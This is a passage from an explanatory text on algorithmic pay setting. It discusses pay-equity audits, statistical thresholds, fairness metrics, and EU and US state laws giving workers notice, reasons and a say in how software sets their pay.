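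When software sorts people into jobs, controlling for job features can hide the effect of its decisions. *Who Gets the Callback?* (2025) tested which job postings language models would recommend men and women for. Within occupations, Llama-3.1 recommended women for better-paid postings, but the gap disappeared once the researchers controlled for features such as whether a job was full-time, part-time or an internship. The model had been steering women towards full-time jobs. The control showed how the gap arose, but the model still treated men and women differently.

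### Google's 2019 pay review

Google's *Ensuring we pay fairly and equitably* describes a yearly cycle that combines a pay model with an audit. An algorithm proposes each employee's pay from the market rate for the job, location, level and performance rating. Managers can adjust the proposed pay if they give a reason. Before the new pay takes effect, analysts run a separate regression for each job at each level, and Google raises pay where they find a significant gap.

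In its pay review published in March 2019, Google gave $9.7 million to 10,677 employees, up from about $270,000 for 228 people the year before. One reason for the increase was that managers had given men less discretionary money than women among Level 4 software engineers, a very large group. Almost half of the total went to closing gaps in offers to new employees, which the review covered for the first time. Men made up about 69% of the workforce and received a larger share of the money than that, according to the Bend Bulletin's *Google discovers that company wage gap favors women* (2019), a reprint from The New York Times.

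The finding about Level 4 was legitimate, because a fair audit must be able to find either men or women underpaid. But the audit compared people only with others at their level. Kelly Ellis, a former engineer who was suing Google, said the company hired her at Level 3, the level for new graduates, despite her four years of experience. Weeks later, she said, it hired a man for the same team at Level 4, though he had graduated the same year she did. If her account is right, the audit would have put the two in separate groups and could have found both correctly paid.

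Joelle Emerson, who ran a diversity consultancy, called this a "flawed and incomplete sense of equality". Google accepted that its analysis was incomplete and began reviewing how it assigned levels. An earlier estimate suggests how much those assignments could matter. eWeek's *Google Denies Labor Department Claim of Unequal Pay for Women* reported a 2017 calculation by the jobs site Glassdoor that men at Google earned 16.3% more than women, but only 1.6% more than women with similar jobs and backgrounds. Most of the raw gap therefore came from differences in the jobs men and women held. Two engineers with four years of experience may not be equally good, so a fair check of levels would also need to consider what Google knew about each when it hired them.

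The next review raised pay for 2% of employees, which cost $5.1 million. Setty (2019) explains in *Our annual pay equity review* that the review still took level and performance as given.

### When a gap is big enough to act on

Google acts on gaps that are statistically significant, which means too large to be a likely result of chance. For two groups of otherwise comparable people, the typical random error in the gap is

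standard error = s × √(1/m + 1/w)

where s is the usual spread of their pay, m the number of men and w the number of women. A gap normally counts as significant if it is about twice the standard error. With a spread of $8,000, a group of 25 men and five women needs a gap of roughly $8,000. With 2,000 of each, $500 is enough. Small teams can therefore pass with serious underpayment, while big ones fail over trivial sums. Google's raises averaged about $900. An employer that tests 100 groups at the usual 5% level should also expect about five to fail by chance.

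A fixed percentage limit does not depend on size. The Swiss Federal Office for Gender Equality sets a limit of 5% and a target of 2.5% in Logib. In the version the office described in 2023, a gap broke the rule only if it exceeded 5% by a statistically significant amount, so a company with a gap of 7% and a standard error of two points would have passed. The office's study concluded that the 5% threshold had worked in practice but was "not scientifically justifiable".

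Nearly all companies pass the 5% threshold in a study commissioned by the Swiss Employers' Association. Swissinfo reports that only three of the 461 companies studied had a pay gap above it. The University of St. Gallen notes that the unexplained gap across the country is 8.1%, and warns that a result below 5% does not rule out discrimination. Part of the difference between the company and national results may come from women working at lower-paying companies, which an audit of a single company cannot detect.

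### Who gets the money

Two audit tools can both find a pay gap but assign raises to different people. *Comparison of the Three Most Prevalent Pay Equity Analysis and Remediation Methods* (Eigen, Adams and Palmiter, 2020) applied several common methods to the same 496 employees of a real company. The table shows the results at comparable thresholds. "Far below" means at least 1.65 standard deviations under the pay the regression predicts.

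| Regression | Who gets a raise | Total cost | Average raise | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One for the whole company | Anyone far below prediction | $171,000 | $11,429 | 15 |
| One for the whole company | Only the underpaid sex, if far below | $152,000 | $12,654 | 12 |
| One for each job group | Anyone far below prediction | $59,600 | $11,926 | 5 |
| One for each job group | Only the underpaid sex, if far below | $53,000 | $13,328 | 4 |
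| One for each job group | Everyone of the underpaid sex in a group with a significant gap | $348,000 | $7,904 | 44 |

The headcounts here are the total costs divided by the average raises. The white paper's text gives the first four the other way round, with 5 and 4 people for the company-wide regression. Those figures do not match the average raises in the paper.

Eigen and colleagues argue for the last method. They point out that equal pay law forbids paying women less because they are women, which can happen to a well-paid woman too, but does not forbid paying somebody far below average. This is a good argument if the aim is to undo the estimated effect of sex. An employer that cares more about its worst-paid people could reasonably object that the method gives a raise to a woman near the top of the range and nothing to a badly paid man.

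Software can also look for the cheapest set of raises that passes the test. This works because some people's pay affects the result more than others'. With pay in dollars, the regression's estimate of the gap is

c = Σ rᵢyᵢ ÷ Σ rᵢ²

where yᵢ is a person's pay and rᵢ is F minus the share of women that the controls predict. In the two-grade company, a third of the higher grade are women, so a woman there has an r of 0.67. In the lower grade, where 64% are women, she has an r of 0.36. If a gap opened up, a dollar for a woman in the higher grade would reduce it almost twice as much as a dollar for a woman in the lower one. A program told to spend as little as possible would start with the better-paid women.

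At one company, this approach cost just under 2% of payroll, while giving every woman a raise would have cost more than 4%, according to the University of Maryland's Smith School of Business (2016). The algorithm recommended raises of at least 50% for five women, including one of 97%. Margrét Bjarnadóttir, one of the researchers, said this "wouldn't fly" and that users could cap the raises. Occasionally, raising a man's pay also shrinks the gap, because a trait he shares with other men then explains more of it. Bjarnadóttir and a co-author founded PayAnalytics, which sells pay audit software, according to Maryland Today. Saving money is a fair aim, but passing the check cheaply can leave most of the underpaid women without a raise.

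The employer also has to choose which groups to test. Google tested for sex worldwide and for race in the United States, and added people aged 40 and over only in its 2019 review. Testing sex and race separately can hide a pay gap that affects, for example, Black women. If Black women are a tenth of the women in a group and earn 5% less than the other women, they lower women's average pay by only half a percent. OFCCP let its staff test combinations of sex and race, but these groups are often too small for a reliable result.

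### Fairness tests that conflict

An auditor can also test a model's recommendations directly. Machine-learning researchers mainly use three tests, which *Fairness Measures for Regression via Probabilistic Classification* (2020) adapts to continuous numbers such as wages. Independence requires the same distribution of recommendations for men and women. Separation requires the same distribution only among men and women whose actual pay is the same. Sufficiency requires that men and women who get the same recommendation have the same distribution of actual pay.

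Suppose a model recommends pay for the two-grade company's staff using only whether they hold a certain certificate, not their grade. Among both men and women, 80% of people in the higher grade and 20% in the lower grade have the certificate, so 56 men and 38 women hold it. These men earn $75,700 on average and these women earn $68,900, because a larger share of these women are in the lower grade.

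| Test | Same recommendation for every certificate holder | Recommendations matched to each sex's average pay |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Fails | Fails |
| Separation | Passes | Fails |
| Sufficiency | Fails | Passes |

The model passes sufficiency only if it recommends about $6,800 less for a woman than for a man with the same certificate. An employer that followed that recommendation would be discriminating by any ordinary standard. To pass independence, the model would have to ignore the certificate or apply a different rule to each sex.

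Separation and sufficiency were designed for predictions such as whether a borrower will repay a loan, where the lender can later observe the true outcome. With pay, the outcome treated as true is the employer's own past decision. If the employer placed women in grades that were too low, a model can pass both tests by reproducing those placements perfectly. *Causal foundations of bias, disparity and fairness* (2022) makes a similar objection about credit limits, which can satisfy sufficiency while carrying over a racial bias in income.

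*Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs* (2024) traces how sex affects the salaries that a hypothetical government tool sets for new employees. The tool is trained on US census data from 2018. The direct effect of sex is the pay difference that remains between men and women who are otherwise alike, and the indirect effect runs through factors such as education and type of work. Removing the indirect effect reduced accuracy the most, so the hypothetical team removed only the direct effect, which narrowed the pay gap the most for each unit of accuracy lost. But accuracy here means agreement with past salaries, so if those were unfair, some of the lost accuracy is an intended result of the correction.

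### Pay differences outside the audit

A pay audit takes the employer's factors and weights as given. If a hospital's scheme awards no points for emotional effort, a care assistant's job may land in a lower band than a technician's, and an audit that compares pay only within bands will never compare the two. Repeating the audit each year will not reveal the mistake. The hospital would have to go back to its job descriptions and rescore the jobs with emotional effort included.

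A yearly payroll file also hides changes in pay from hour to hour. Suppose the shift app pays Ana $20 an hour for Saturdays and Bea $17 for the same shifts, and Bea makes up the difference by working an equal number of hours at night for $23. Both average $20 an hour, so the file shows equal pay, although Bea had to work nights to get it. Controlling for night work would expose the difference, but only if the file records each shift separately.

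Even a complete record of shifts worked leaves out the offers that people refused and the shifts the app never showed them. To audit the app, the hospital would need to store every offer, along with its time, its wage and which workers could see it. It would also have to decide whether unpaid waiting counts as working time.

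## Giving workers notice, reasons and a say

The hospital could build, audit and correct its pay model without telling the care assistant about it. She could not then tell the hospital that the scheme gives no points for calming a dying patient's family, and an audit that takes the scheme as given would not find the omission. So the last step in building a pay model is to decide who is told about it, who can object, and who must approve the factors and weights.

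Lawmakers have tried requiring employers to use a particular method of comparing jobs, requiring them to disclose and review what their software does, and forbidding them to use certain data. Unions have tried bargaining over the pay model.

| Approach | Example | What comes into the open | What can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Require a method | The EU's Pay Transparency Directive | Gaps between men and women in work of equal value | How software arrived at one person's raise |
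| Require disclosure and review | A Colorado law that applies from January 2027 | That software influenced someone's pay, and the kinds of data it used | The weights, and what colleagues earn |
| Ban certain data | A Colorado bill that the governor vetoed | The data an employer may still use | Bias in the permitted data |
| Bargain | A union contract or works council agreement | Whatever the workers' side is strong enough to ask for | Whatever both sides prefer not to discuss |

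### The EU's required method

EU countries had until 7 June 2026 to write the Pay Transparency Directive into national law. It applies to points schemes on paper as well as to software. An employer's pay structure must allow people to compare jobs by skills, effort, responsibility and working conditions, plus any other factor relevant to the job. If the workers have representatives, the employer must agree these criteria with them.

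The directive also gives rights to individuals. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), employers must tell applicants the starting pay or pay range early enough for them to negotiate. Employers may not ask applicants what they earned before, or stop workers from disclosing their pay to enforce equal pay rights. Workers can also ask for the average pay of men and of women who do the same work as them or work of equal value.

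Employers with at least 100 workers must report seven measures of their pay gap. Most describe the whole workforce, such as the gaps in average pay, median pay and bonuses. The most important measure for comparable worth is the gap within each category of workers whose jobs are of equal value. If that gap is 5% or more in any category, the employer must examine pay jointly with the workers' representatives, unless it can justify the gap on objective grounds or corrects it within six months.

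Suppose the hospital employs 40 care assistants at $19 an hour, of whom 36 are women, and 20 technicians at $32, of whom 16 are men. If the two jobs are in one category, the women in it average $20.30 and the men $29.40, a gap of 31%. The hospital would have to show that something other than sex explains the gap, for example with records of technician vacancies it could not fill. If the jobs are in separate categories, neither category has a gap, so the hospital would not have to explain the difference in pay.

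The choice of weights can determine whether an employer reports the pay gap between the two jobs. With the International Labour Organization guide's example weights, the jobs share a 10% band under the EU toolkit, but the alternative weights that favoured responsibility would put them in different bands. Both schemes use the directive's four criteria, so an employer could follow the required method and never report the gap because of the weights it chose. Workers' representatives who see only the names of the criteria would miss this, so they also need the weights and the scores.

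The 5% test also applies only to categories that include both men and women. A care home whose carers are all women has no gap to report among them, however little it pays. A carer there would have to bring her own claim. Under the directive, she could support it with statistics or argue about how the employer would have treated a man. Kristine Bartlett's case in New Zealand relied on a similar comparison.

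Requiring firms to report pay by sex can narrow the pay gap, but firms can do this without raising the pay of the workers they underpaid. Bennedsen, Simintzi and colleagues (2022), in *Do Firms Respond to Gender Pay Gap Transparency?*, studied a 2006 Danish law that imposed this requirement. The gap at firms covered by the law narrowed by about two percentage points compared with firms just too small to be covered, mainly because men's pay grew more slowly.

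### Six countries out of 27

Only Italy, Lithuania, Malta and Slovakia had fully written the directive into national law by the 7 June deadline, according to National Law Review's *EU Pay Transparency* (2026). Greece followed in July. In mid-September, Euractiv's *Règles de transparence salariale* (2026) ("Pay transparency rules") reported that the European Commission had not begun formal proceedings against any of the other 22 member states.

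Deloitte's *EU Pay Transparency Directive Legal Tracker* (2026) shows which countries had implemented the directive by 20 November. Spain had become the sixth the day before, by a decree that took effect at once. Finland's parliament had passed its laws, but the president had not yet ratified them. Austria and Belgium had rules only for parts of the public sector. Germany, Hungary, Ireland, Luxembourg and Slovenia had not published a text. Sweden had drafted a complete set of rules, but its government said it did not intend to put them to parliament and wanted the EU to reopen the directive.

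The national versions also differ in ways that affect what a pay model has to show:

| Country | Rule | Why it matters for a pay model |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | The law presumes that the job levels in national collective agreements comply | If an agreement undervalues care work, a care worker has to overcome that presumption |
| Lithuania | The state calculates the gaps from payroll data that employers file each month | Employers have less room to choose a flattering calculation |
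| Poland | Current law compares jobs on three factors and leaves out working conditions until a pending bill passes | Infections, threats and night shifts may count for less |
| Netherlands (bill) | Annual pay figures make no correction for part-time work | Part of a reported gap may reflect hours, not pay rates |
| Malta | Employers must answer a worker's request within eight days, not the directive's two months | A worker can get the figures in time to use them in a negotiation |

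Italy's presumption is reasonable if employers and unions compared the jobs carefully when they negotiated the levels, but they may not have. Lithuania's approach is attractive for small employers, which would otherwise have to pay a consultant, though the state still depends on each employer to group its jobs sensibly. Every employer in Lithuania, whatever its size, must have its pay system approved or reviewed by the end of 2026, after informing and consulting staff.

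In most of these countries, employers with at least 150 workers must submit their first reports by 7 June 2027. Those with 100 to 149 have until 2031. It is too early to tell whether the joint assessments will lead employers to change their weights or only to adjust some wages.

### Notice and review of automated decisions

A pay gap report describes groups, so it doesn't explain why a particular care assistant got a 2% raise. For that, she needs a law that entitles her to reasons for a decision about her. Four recent sets of rules do this to some extent, and all apply to pay, but none covers every kind of pay model.

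| Rules | Pay decisions covered | What a worker can learn | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Platform Work Directive | Earnings on work apps, including the price of each task | The main parameters, their relative importance, and an explanation of a decision | National laws due by 2 December 2026 |
| EU AI Act | AI used for decisions about the terms of employment, which should include pay | That the employer uses the system, and its role in a significant decision | 2 December 2027 |
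| Colorado's SB 26-189 | Software that materially influences an employee's pay | That software had a role and, after a bad outcome, which kinds of data it used | 1 January 2027 |
| California's privacy rules | Software that sets pay with little or no human involvement | How the software works and how the business used its output | 1 January 2027 |

The Platform Work Directive goes furthest on pay. It covers self-employed workers as well as employees, and explicitly includes the pricing of individual assignments. Platforms must disclose the main parameters their software uses, their relative importance, and how a worker's own data or behaviour affects the result. If Ana and Bea, the two care assistants with different Saturday offers, found their shifts through an independent nursing app in the EU, they could ask whether accepting low offers had lowered later ones. The directive probably would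 not apply if the hospital ran the app only for its own staff.

Platforms must also review the effects of their software at least every two years and involve workers' representatives in the review. The representatives can bring in an expert, and the platform must pay if it has more than 250 workers in the country. This is sensible because a list of parameters is of little use to someone who cannot test their effects.

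The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, treats systems that help decide the terms of a job as high-risk. Employers will have to tell workers and their representatives before using one, and anyone significantly affected by a decision can ask for an explanation of the system's role. The EU's "digital omnibus" amendments postpone these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The Act's definition of AI excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, so it would not cover a spreadsheet that multiplies scores by declared weights, even though those weights may affect pay more than any AI tool the hospital uses.

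### How Colorado's law would apply to a raise

In May 2026 Colorado replaced its 2024 law on AI discrimination with a narrower one. Bloomberg Law's *Colorado Joins States Favoring AI Disclosure Over Audit Mandates* (2026) describes the change as part of a wider move by American states away from compulsory bias audits. The article mentions hiring, promotions and firing, but the statute, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, also lists compensation. The statute exempts healthcare providers from most of its rules, except when they make employment decisions, so the hospital would have to comply if it were in Colorado.

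Suppose the hospital's software recommends a 2% raise for the care assistant and 4% for a colleague, and their manager approves both. The law applies if the recommendation was more than a trivial factor and affected the result. The hospital must give notice in advance that it uses such software, though a prominent public notice with a link is enough. If the decision is an "adverse outcome", the hospital has 30 days to tell the care assistant in plain language what it decided and what part the software played. She can then ask for the software's name, version and developer, and for the types and sources of the personal data it used.

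She may never get that explanation, because her raise may not count as an adverse outcome. An adverse outcome is one that denies or materially reduces pay, or that sets terms materially worse than similar people get and is likely to limit a person's opportunities. Her pay went up, and the hospital could argue that a gap of two percentage points does not limit anyone's opportunities. She cannot easily dispute this because she does not know that her colleague got 4%. Colorado's attorney general must adopt rules by 1 January 2027 on what explanations must contain, and may also clarify when software "materially influences" a decision. It would be useful for the rules to include an example involving raises.

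If she gets an explanation, she can correct false facts, such as a record that missed ten of her night shifts, but not opinions, predictions or scores. She could not use this right to change a "low potential" rating, although biased potential ratings accounted for much of the promotion gap at the retail chain with the nine-box grid. To challenge the rating, she would need a human review, which the hospital must offer only as far as it is "commercially reasonable".

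The standard for the review is good. The reviewer needs training, the authority to change the decision, and enough information to understand the main factors behind the software's output. The reviewer must also look at the underlying evidence, not simply default to the output. A manager who glances at a recommended raise and clicks "approve" would not meet this standard.

The law has a larger gap at an earlier step in the pay model, where jobs are graded. It covers software that processes personal data to help decide something about an individual. Software that reads a job description and assigns the job a grade uses no personal data, so the law probably does not cover it. The care assistant could learn why she got 2% and not 4%, but not why her job pays $19.

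Enforcement may also be weak. Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, and an employer normally gets 60 days to fix a violation before facing a lawsuit. Legislators gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the law would require less than half of one full-time employee's time. Workers can still sue under existing discrimination law, and the relevant records that employers must keep for three years might help them. Vendors must also tell employers about updates likely to change a product's results, so the hospital would know when to repeat its tests.

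### California's human involvement test

California's privacy agency has written rules on using software to set salaries, bonuses and pay for individual assignments, including pay for independent contractors. The rules apply to larger for-profit businesses and some others that trade in personal data, so a charitable hospital would usually be exempt. Businesses already using such software have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

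California's rules apply only if software replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. If a manager understands the recommendation, weighs it with other information and has the authority to change it, the business does not have to give notice or explain anything. This usefully encourages real review by managers. But Castilla's work at the American service company found that managers who had discretion over raises gave less to women than to men with the same ratings. A decision can therefore be unfair even if a person is involved at every stage, and the rules give a worker affected by such a decision less information than one whose pay is set by software.

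Colorado avoids this problem by applying its rules when software influenced a decision, even if it didn't replace the manager. The drawback is more notices, many of them about decisions that nobody disputes.

### Colorado's vetoed ban on personal wages

If the law requires only disclosure, an employer can still use Bea's need for money against her as long as it tells her. In May 2026 Colorado's legislature passed House Bill 26-1210 to stop employers from doing this when they set pay, and sellers from doing it when they set individual prices. The bill passed the Senate 19 to 15 and the House 41 to 23.

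The bill would have applied to algorithms that analyse "surveillance data". Colorado Politics' *Colorado governor rejects bill to ban individualized pricing* (2026) explains that this meant information about things such as people's personal characteristics, online behaviour or biometrics, obtained through observation or inference. The bill would have barred employers from making such an algorithm's output a substantial factor in the wage they offered an individual. The official summary, the Colorado General Assembly's *Prohibit Surveillance Price & Wage Setting* (2026), gives one exception for wages. Employers could set individual pay based solely on data about a worker's seniority or the tasks the job required, if they told workers what data they used and how.

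The app that offered Ana $20 and Bea $17 would almost certainly have broken this rule, since it based their pay on a record of the offers they had accepted. Paying everyone $4 extra at night would have remained legal because it does not depend on who works the shift. The bill would also have required employers to publish procedures for workers to see and challenge their data. It did not protect public employees, such as staff at a public hospital.

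Governor Jared Polis vetoed Colorado's HB 26-1210 on 2 June. In his veto letter, quoted in Colorado Newsline's *Colorado bill to ban surveillance prices, wages vetoed by Gov. Polis* (2026), he objected that the bill would "punish differentially lower prices, not just higher prices" and that shoppers would lose discounts. The US Chamber of Commerce had asked him to veto it. Writing for the Chamber, Richards argued in *Veto of HB 26-1210 from Governor Polis* (2026) that the definitions were broad enough to cover ordinary pay tools and that letting individuals sue would encourage abusive lawsuits.

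Supporters replied that the bill already protected common discounts. EPIC, a privacy organisation that had testified for the bill, called the governor's reason untrue in *Colorado Governor Vetoes Surveillance Pricing Bill* (2026). The official summary largely supports EPIC's claim, listing exemptions for loyalty programmes, bulk purchases, discounts for groups such as teachers, and reductions for people on low incomes.

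Those exemptions are for shoppers, however. The one for wages is much narrower and mentions seniority and tasks but not performance. If software used patients' comments about a care assistant's manner to recommend her raise, the hospital might have had to argue that the comments were not surveillance data. The Chamber's complaint is therefore stronger for merit pay than for discounts. The bill would also have stopped an app from using a worker's data to offer her more, as in the earlier example of the worker who would accept only $28 because she had to pay a babysitter.

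A narrower bill could have dealt with both objections. It could forbid employers to use evidence of what a worker will accept, such as her past acceptances, debts or requests for early payment, while allowing data about how well she works. Or it could let employers use personal data to raise an offer above a published rate but never to lower one below it. The second rule is easier to check, because a worker only has to compare her offer with the published rate. An employer could get around it by publishing a very low rate and raising nearly everybody's offers by different amounts. A legislature would therefore also have to say how employers should set the rate, for example at the median of what they paid for the same work last month.

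### What California left out of SB 947

California's governor signed SB 947, a law on workplace software, on 30 September 2026. It takes effect on 1 July 2027, and its main rules concern discipline and dismissal. An employer may not rely solely on software for either. If it relies mainly on software, a person must corroborate the result with other evidence or the data behind it, and the employer must give the employee written notice. The employee can also ask for a description of the data about her that the software used.

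The law has no specific rule for pay, so it would not stop the hospital from letting software set every raise without telling anyone. Some of its general bans would still apply to a pay tool. An employer may not use software to break labour or civil rights law, to infer an employee's sex, race or other protected status, or to predict that someone will exercise a legal right and then punish her for it. For example, an employer could not legally cut the bonuses of workers who the software predicts will join a union.

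The June version of the bill, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed, would have stopped employers from predicting workers' behaviour to make decisions about their pay. The final text bans predictions only when they concern the exercise of legal rights. It therefore still allows employers to use a flight-risk score to give bigger raises to people who are likely to leave.

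Amendments to SB 947 also removed workers' right to sue for damages themselves, and replaced their right to a copy of 12 months of their data with a right to a description of it. They changed "worker" to "employee" and removed references to deactivation, which means removing someone from an app, from most of the text. The penalty is $500 per violation, which for a large employer is less than the cost of investigating one complaint, although a court can also award other remedies.

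### Bargaining over the weights

A law can require an employer to publish the weights in its pay model, but it can hardly set the weight of a night shift for every hospital. Unions and employers can settle that through bargaining. In the 1940s, the United Steelworkers and the large American steel companies bargained over the method of setting pay as well as the wages. They jointly developed a job evaluation plan with 12 factors and wrote it into their contracts, so a worker who thought the company had put a job in the wrong class could file a grievance.

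American employers with a union must still bargain over pay and give the union the information it needs to bargain, which could include the inputs to a pay model. Contract terms on monitoring software have tended to focus on job security. The Teamsters' national contract with the delivery company UPS, for example, has barred the company from firing a driver based solely on GPS data, except in cases of dishonesty. A similar clause for pay might require the employer to show the union every input that can change a wage and to get its agreement before adding another.

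SB 947 will test how well unions can use this power. Its rules do not apply to workers under a union contract that explicitly waives them, sets wages and working conditions, and "provides protection from algorithmic management". The law does not specify how much protection is enough. A strong union could trade the statute's limited rules on dismissal for real control over pay software, but a weak one might get only a vague promise in return. Only about one in ten American workers belongs to a union, so most cannot make either trade.

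European law gives more workers a say in how pay is set. In Germany, employers and elected works councils decide together on the principles of pay and on new methods of setting it, unless a union agreement already covers them. If they cannot agree, a conciliation board decides. Deloitte notes that the Dutch transparency bill would require the works council's consent to the criteria for job evaluation. The European Commission has also consulted employers and unions on whether a Quality Jobs Act, which it planned to propose at the end of 2026, should regulate algorithmic management in ordinary workplaces. Parliament and national governments would still have to agree on any such rules, and employers would then get time to prepare.

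Workers' representatives do not always speak for the people whom a pay model undervalues. If technicians run the hospital's union, they may prefer weights that favour training. In Iowa, bargaining moved some of the money intended for women to union members and supervisors. To reduce this risk, the hospital can give workers in the lowest-paid jobs reserved seats on the committee that approves the weights, and show the committee how each proposed set of weights would change every job's score.

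The committee also needs the power to reject a model. If managers ask for comments on a finished model a week before launch, members can correct little more than minor errors in the job descriptions. Steinberg and Haignere's list of overlooked work is most useful before anyone has chosen the model's factors.

### Whether reasons and a voice make pay feel fairer

Explaining a pay decision can reduce resentment, as Greenberg (1990) found in *Employee Theft as a Reaction to Underpayment Inequity*. A manufacturer cut pay by 15% for ten weeks at two plants. At one, managers explained the reasons fully and with evident regret, and at the other they said little. Theft rose at both compared with a third plant where pay had not changed, but it rose much less where managers had explained the cut. Workers there also felt less unfairly paid.

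Each condition was tested at only one plant, so other differences between the plants may have contributed to the result. The result also casts doubt on satisfaction as a test of fairness, since both groups lost the same 15%. A considerate explanation could make an underpaid care assistant more satisfied with a wage that should be raised.

Information can have the opposite effect when it shows workers that they earn less than their peers. In *Inequality at Work*, Card, Mas and colleagues (2012) told a random selection of University of California employees about a website that listed everyone's salary. Those who earned less than the median for their department and type of job became less satisfied and more interested in leaving, while those who earned more did not become any happier. This does not by itself justify keeping pay secret, because the lower-paid employees were reacting to real differences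 and some of them may have been right to object.

*Procedural Justice in Algorithmic Fairness* (Lee, Jain and colleagues, 2019) tested explanation and control separately, in a laboratory where groups used an algorithm to divide goods among themselves. Describing the algorithm's standards of fairness did not make people see the result as fairer. Showing them how it reached the result had mixed effects, because some people discovered that others had done better. Letting the group change the division consistently made it seem fairer, partly because people saw how hard it was to satisfy everybody.

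None of these studies tested software that sets wages in a real workplace. Dividing goods in a laboratory is also easier than dividing a payroll, where a raise for one person may mean less for another and managers have more power than staff. Still, the studies give the hospital reason to doubt that a well-written notice will be enough, and reason to let staff change something about how their pay is set.

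Openness can also improve pay decisions, regardless of how people feel about them, as it may have done at the company studied in Castilla's *Accounting for the Gap*.

### Who approves, who sees and who can object

The hospital can apply all this by treating each part of the pay model separately, since different people are able to judge each one.

| Part of the model | Who approves it | What the care assistant sees | What she can challenge |
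|---|---|---|---|
| Factors, levels and weights | A committee of managers and staff, including the lowest-paid jobs | The full scheme and her job's score on each factor | Missing work or a wrong level |
| Wage line and market premiums | The finance director, with the committee's agreement | The benchmark jobs, and the size and end date of each premium | A premium with no shortage behind it |
| Rating and raise | Her manager and a second reviewer | Her rating, the evidence for it and the table of raises | The facts and the rating |
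| Shift offers | The committee | The published rate and every personal input | An offer below the published rate |

Letting employees challenge their ratings goes beyond Colorado's right of correction. Managers will object that every disappointed employee will appeal. The hospital could limit appeals to employees who cite specific evidence, and it could count how many succeed. If hardly any do, the ratings may be sound, or the reviewers may be approving whatever they receive. To help find out which, the hospital could give a few of the same cases to a reviewer from another hospital, without the original rating.

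The reasons should be specific enough that a worker could find a mistake in them. "Your pay reflects your role, market conditions and individual factors" could apply to anyone. A useful explanation for the care assistant would be that her job scores 696 points, that the hospital's wage line puts a job with that score at about $26 an hour, and that the hospital pays her $19 because other employers do. She could then check the points, question the choice of employers and ask why the hospital follows the market both when that raises technicians' pay above the line and when it lowers hers below it.

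A hospital's lawyer may advise against putting the reason for a wage in writing, because it could become evidence in a discrimination case in the United States or support an equal value claim in Britain. This real risk explains why voluntary disclosure tends to be vague. But managers who are unwilling to write the reason down should ask whether they are willing to defend the wage.

Individual appeals may also fail to correct a flaw in the scheme itself. If thirty care assistants complain that their scores leave out work with grieving families, each reviewer may reply that they applied the scheme correctly. The hospital should record appeals by job and subject, and send the factor back to the committee when the same omission keeps coming up.
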